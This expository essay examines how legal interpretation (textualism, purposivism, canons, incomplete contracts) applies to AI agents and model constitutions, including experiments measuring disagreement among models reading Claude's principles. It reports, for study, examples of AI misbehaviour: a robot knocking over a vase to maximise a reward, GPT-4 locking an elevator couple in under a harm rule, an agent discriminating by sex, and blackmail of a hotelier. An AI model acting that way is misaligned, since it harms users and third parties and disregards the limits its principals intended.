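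A single district judge who adopts an eccentric reading of a rule could change the behavior of every agent at once, which would also increase the pressure on judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, randomly chosen from around the country, should hear such disputes first. If one judge in ten would adopt the eccentric reading, a panel of three deciding by majority would adopt it only 2.8% of the time, assuming the judges decide independently.

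### Textualism, purposivism and perfect enforcement

Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who gives most weight to the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, who gives most weight to the law's purpose. This makes Fuller's disagreement with Hart a design decision. In Fuller's railway station, a textualist agent would report the passenger who had nodded off, while a purposivist agent would probably report the man with the blanket. An agent that predicts how courts will rule can use the relevant court's approach, but that doesn't help when judges on the same court are divided.

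A human judge also makes this choice, but only for the cases that come before her, whereas a developer makes it for every copy of an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues add in their workshop report that laws often divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and companies, so an interpretation applied automatically on a large scale also redistributes money or power.

Automatic compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. The report cites research on what would happen if regulators replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR with comprehensive automated monitoring. Rarely enforced provisions could become strictly binding, even if legislators never intended that.

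The report therefore concludes that agents probably shouldn't obey perfectly, at least for many laws. Somebody then has to choose the exceptions. A developer who lets a car exceed the speed limit by 5 mph has in effect set a new limit for its customers, but can't decide, as a police officer can, that a particular driver was dangerous at 3 mph over.

An agent can also break one law by obeying another. The report describes an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might refuse a man's request because he could be planning a crime, yet grant the same request from a woman. Its developer, who wanted it to prevent crime, might instead have given it a discriminatory policy.

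### Filling gaps in instructions

Courts also settle what people owe each other when their agreements don't cover a situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goals designers give AI systems to contracts that can't cover every event. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it carries boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with the same written terms would walk around the vase, because she knows that her contract includes unwritten duties and that a court could enforce some of them.

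Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress the institutions, such as law and custom, that supply the missing terms of incomplete contracts, whereas economists had mostly studied how to design better incentives for such contracts. The two want researchers to build AI systems that can predict which terms a community would add. Such a system would have to interpret every instruction, even one with no difficult words. A formal ontology of boxes, rooms and vases wouldn't be enough, since the robot may classify the vase perfectly and still give it no value.

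In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) develops a similar idea across more areas of law. He criticizes scholars for treating law as an umpire that penalizes AI systems for misbehaving, and suggests also using it as a coach. In his example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a date in May 2027. The best available room costs $1,000 because the Indianapolis 500 is that day, and an equally good hotel in neighboring Indianapolis costs much less. The user hasn't said whether they are going to the race.

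Boeglin divides the difficulty into four parts. The agent must stay within its authority, know whose interests it serves, work out what that person wants, and respect ethical limits. He finds legal guidance on each. Agency law implies that ChatGPT should not pick a worse hotel room that earns OpenAI a higher commission. Contract law offers implied terms and canons for reading the user's request in light of past bookings and commercial practice. Criminal law forbids the agent to blackmail the hotelier for a discount, even if its user wouldn't mind.

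Boeglin lists among the likely objections that law is human-centric. Its implied terms grew out of dealings between people who could assume a good deal about each other. His broader argument is a partial answer, because controlling an agent and interpreting its orders are old problems, and law has governed people's relationships with earlier technologies as well as with each other. This answer is stronger for the hotel booking, where a human travel agent faces the same choice, than for a fleet of robots that all act on one reading at once.

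Boeglin and O'Keefe also co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a survey by a large group led by Noam Kolt. It distinguishes three lines of research: making AI systems comply with the content of laws, borrowing legal methods of interpretation, and using legal concepts as a blueprint for trustworthy systems. Legal methods of interpretation can also be applied to rules that aren't laws, so researchers have been able to test them on the rules developers write for their own models.

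### Fifty-six principles and five models

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) begins with an experiment on GPT-4. The researchers told the model that it operated a hypothetical elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They also told it that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in to protect them. Later, under the same rule, it changed its reading of "harm" and let them out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good.

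A model can also settle what a rule means during training. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using principles written in ordinary language. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers use these judgments to train the new model. The judging model's interpretation of the principle therefore shapes the new model's behavior, without the hearing or published opinion there might be in a court case.

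To measure how much such readings vary, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude and rephrased them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They drew 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Five open models (two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama) then judged whether the chatbot's responses complied with the rules. The models applied all 56 rules to a subset of 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

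For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because if each model independently departed from a common answer in just 13% of conversations, at least one of the five would depart in half of them. The second is more serious, since five models answering by coin toss would disagree about 94% of the time. The models weren't necessarily answering at random, though. If a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one, a strict reader could say that the recipe shows no desire to benefit humanity and so breaks the rule, while a relaxed reader could say that the rule doesn't apply to soup. If two models always read the rule strictly and the other three always read it loosely, they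 would disagree over every recipe.

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and, for a yes-or-no question, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they split evenly. For a 3–2 split, the two shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so:

entropy = −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits. With five judges, then, a single dissenter already takes the measure most of the way to its maximum.

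### Canons and rewritten rules

Legal systems can reduce such disagreement by telling judges how to read laws or by telling legislators to write them more clearly. He et al. tried both approaches. First they gave all five models the same interpretive instruction, testing twelve in turn: a narrow reading modeled on textualism, a broad one modeled on purposivism, and ten that followed more specific canons.

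Without instruction, the models tended toward the broad reading, but this varied by rule. Most read a rule against harm to non-Western cultural traditions narrowly and a rule about existential risks broadly. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without instruction. Many of the canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. A developer therefore can't simply pick one canon for a whole constitution.

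In the second experiment, He and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, act as twelve readers by judging under each of the twelve instructions. They showed a smaller model examples on which these readers disagreed, had it propose new wordings, and kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In another version, they trained the smaller model by rewarding agreement among the readers and penalizing large changes to the text. The table shows the results for the five rules on which the readers disagreed most.

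| Original duty | Revised duty | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
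| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among twelve readers gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. The fourth rule's original score is therefore equivalent to one dissenter in every conversation, and its revised score to one dissenter in about 8% of them. This large improvement held on conversations the smaller model hadn't seen. But the twelve readers were one model given twelve prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that models from different companies would agree as closely on the new wording.

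### Why agreement among models is not correctness

Three of the revised rules replace a duty to act with a duty to avoid something. A soup recipe neither discourages nor promotes torture, so it divided the readers under the original rule but is an easy case under the revised one. Much of the improvement may come from settling what to do when a rule is irrelevant. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies.

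The revision also weakens the rule. If a user praises slavery and the chatbot politely changes the subject, it arguably breaks the original duty to oppose slavery but complies with the revised rule. Seven people compared the wordings, and most found no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. He et al. still acknowledge that revisions can change what a rule requires.

Entropy doesn't measure such a loss, because it depends only on how the votes divide. Five judges get the same score whether they all say a response complies or all say it doesn't. A 4–1 split scores 0.72 bits whether the majority or the lone dissenter is right. If a landlord replaced "treat applicants fairly" with "record a reason for every rejection," her agents would agree almost perfectly while rejecting people for terrible reasons.

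Agreement among models is valuable in itself, since applicants shouldn't be treated differently because different models read their files. When judges agree independently, that is also some evidence that they are right, but models that learned from much of the same text may share mistakes. Five models can agree on what "vehicle" means and still differ from the city's courts or residents, so somebody has to compare their answers to find out.

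Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise to remove. They argue that when the models disagree over what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of conversations, the rule leaves the models to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They would find unanimity more troubling, because it would make one of several defensible readings look like the only one. The recipe example suggests that some of the disagreement is over a trivial question of scope, to which the objection hardly applies. The objection is much stronger for conversations about war or medicine.

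### How developers tell models to read their rules

Developers have begun to include interpretive instructions in the documents that govern their models. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains reasons, whereas the older one listed short principles. Where a passage needs interpretation, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. This resembles Dworkin's view that a judge should show a legal practice in its best light.

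Anthropic writes in the constitution that it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean "whatever these words normally mean," with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. It doesn't define them further, much like the father in Dworkin's example, who gives his children the concept of fairness without his own conception of it. A model could in principle conclude that its developer is wrong about ethics. The constitution also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but these apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude would knowingly do the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing so. Anthropic thus uses a rule for what Hart called the settled core and leaves the penumbra to judgment, under a standard.

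OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, relies more on ranking instructions by their source. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A higher instruction overrides a lower one that conflicts with its wording or implied intent. If two of the highest rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The document also contains sample conversations with good and bad replies, which work somewhat like precedents.

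Suppose a landlord's software tells a model to discuss only rental applications, and a tenant asks it how to appeal a rejection. Under the Model Spec, the model would consider what the landlord probably intended. Claude would also weigh the landlord's instructions, but it would interpret its own duties to the tenant in the way that makes its constitution most coherent as a whole. Both approaches require the model to look beyond literal wording. Ranking the sources of instructions makes it easier to predict which instruction prevails in a conflict, but it doesn't determine what that instruction means. Looking for the most coherent interpretation can address meaning, but two careful readers may disagree about which interpretation that is.

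Both companies also keep final authority over what their documents mean. Anthropic's constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety questions where the parties Claude answers to diverge. The stated reason is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not that Anthropic has any special wisdom. This matches Hart's distinction between a final decision and an infallible one. But the company that settles the meaning also wrote the document, trains the model and judges the results, which is the concentration of power that Hildebrandt warns about. The tenant can't appeal to Anthropic or OpenAI over the meaning of "ethical," but she can sue the landlord, and the court will apply housing law rather than either company's document.

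### Questions the law leaves open

Courts sometimes decline to settle questions they have the power to settle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges who decide only the dispute before them and avoid broad theories, so that later courts can reconsider. Judges can also hold that a case has come too early, or that the person bringing it has no right to sue, which leaves the public time to argue. Diplomats likewise leave clauses open so that states with different interests can sign, and legislators may agree on the word "fair" because each expects a different reading to prevail.

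A model that returns only one reading can end such an argument without anyone deciding to end it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. Their examples include the Iowa library case and the US Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, an older system built from fixed questions. A taxpayer using it may have to say whether an expense was "necessary", and if she says yes, the program bases its answer on that. She may rely on the answer and later discover that courts disagree. The program has no authority to settle the question, but most users never get another answer.

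They also worry about the effect of many such answers over time. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic," later studies may treat its labels as facts. If every landlord's agent interprets "fair" as applying the same cutoffs to everyone, tenants and landlords may stop hearing the case for considering individual circumstances. Courts can overrule a precedent, but only after someone notices that another reading is possible.

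Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. A robot at the park gate can't wait for public debate to settle the question, though it can take the longer route and report that the rule is unclear. Their remedies are for cases where the choice can wait or people can make it. Developers could train models to recognize when a question has several reasonable readings and to list them or ask which one the user means. A chatbot could show competing readings side by side with the reasons for each. A moderation system could compare a new post with examples that people have already allowed or forbidden, as a common-law judge compares a new case with earlier ones.

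The most practical remedy for the screening agent comes from content moderation, where a system applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to the people who write the policy if the verdicts differ. The landlord could have her agent read each file under ten wordings of her rule about eviction cases. If 50 of 1,000 files produced mixed results, she would read those 50 herself and perhaps clarify the rule.

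This method finds cases in which the model's answer changes with the wording. A model that always takes "dismissed" to mean that the tenant lost will give the same answer under all ten wordings, so the landlord will never review the case. The tenant might catch the mistake if the landlord tells her how the agent read her record and lets her take the dispute to someone who can overrule the agent.
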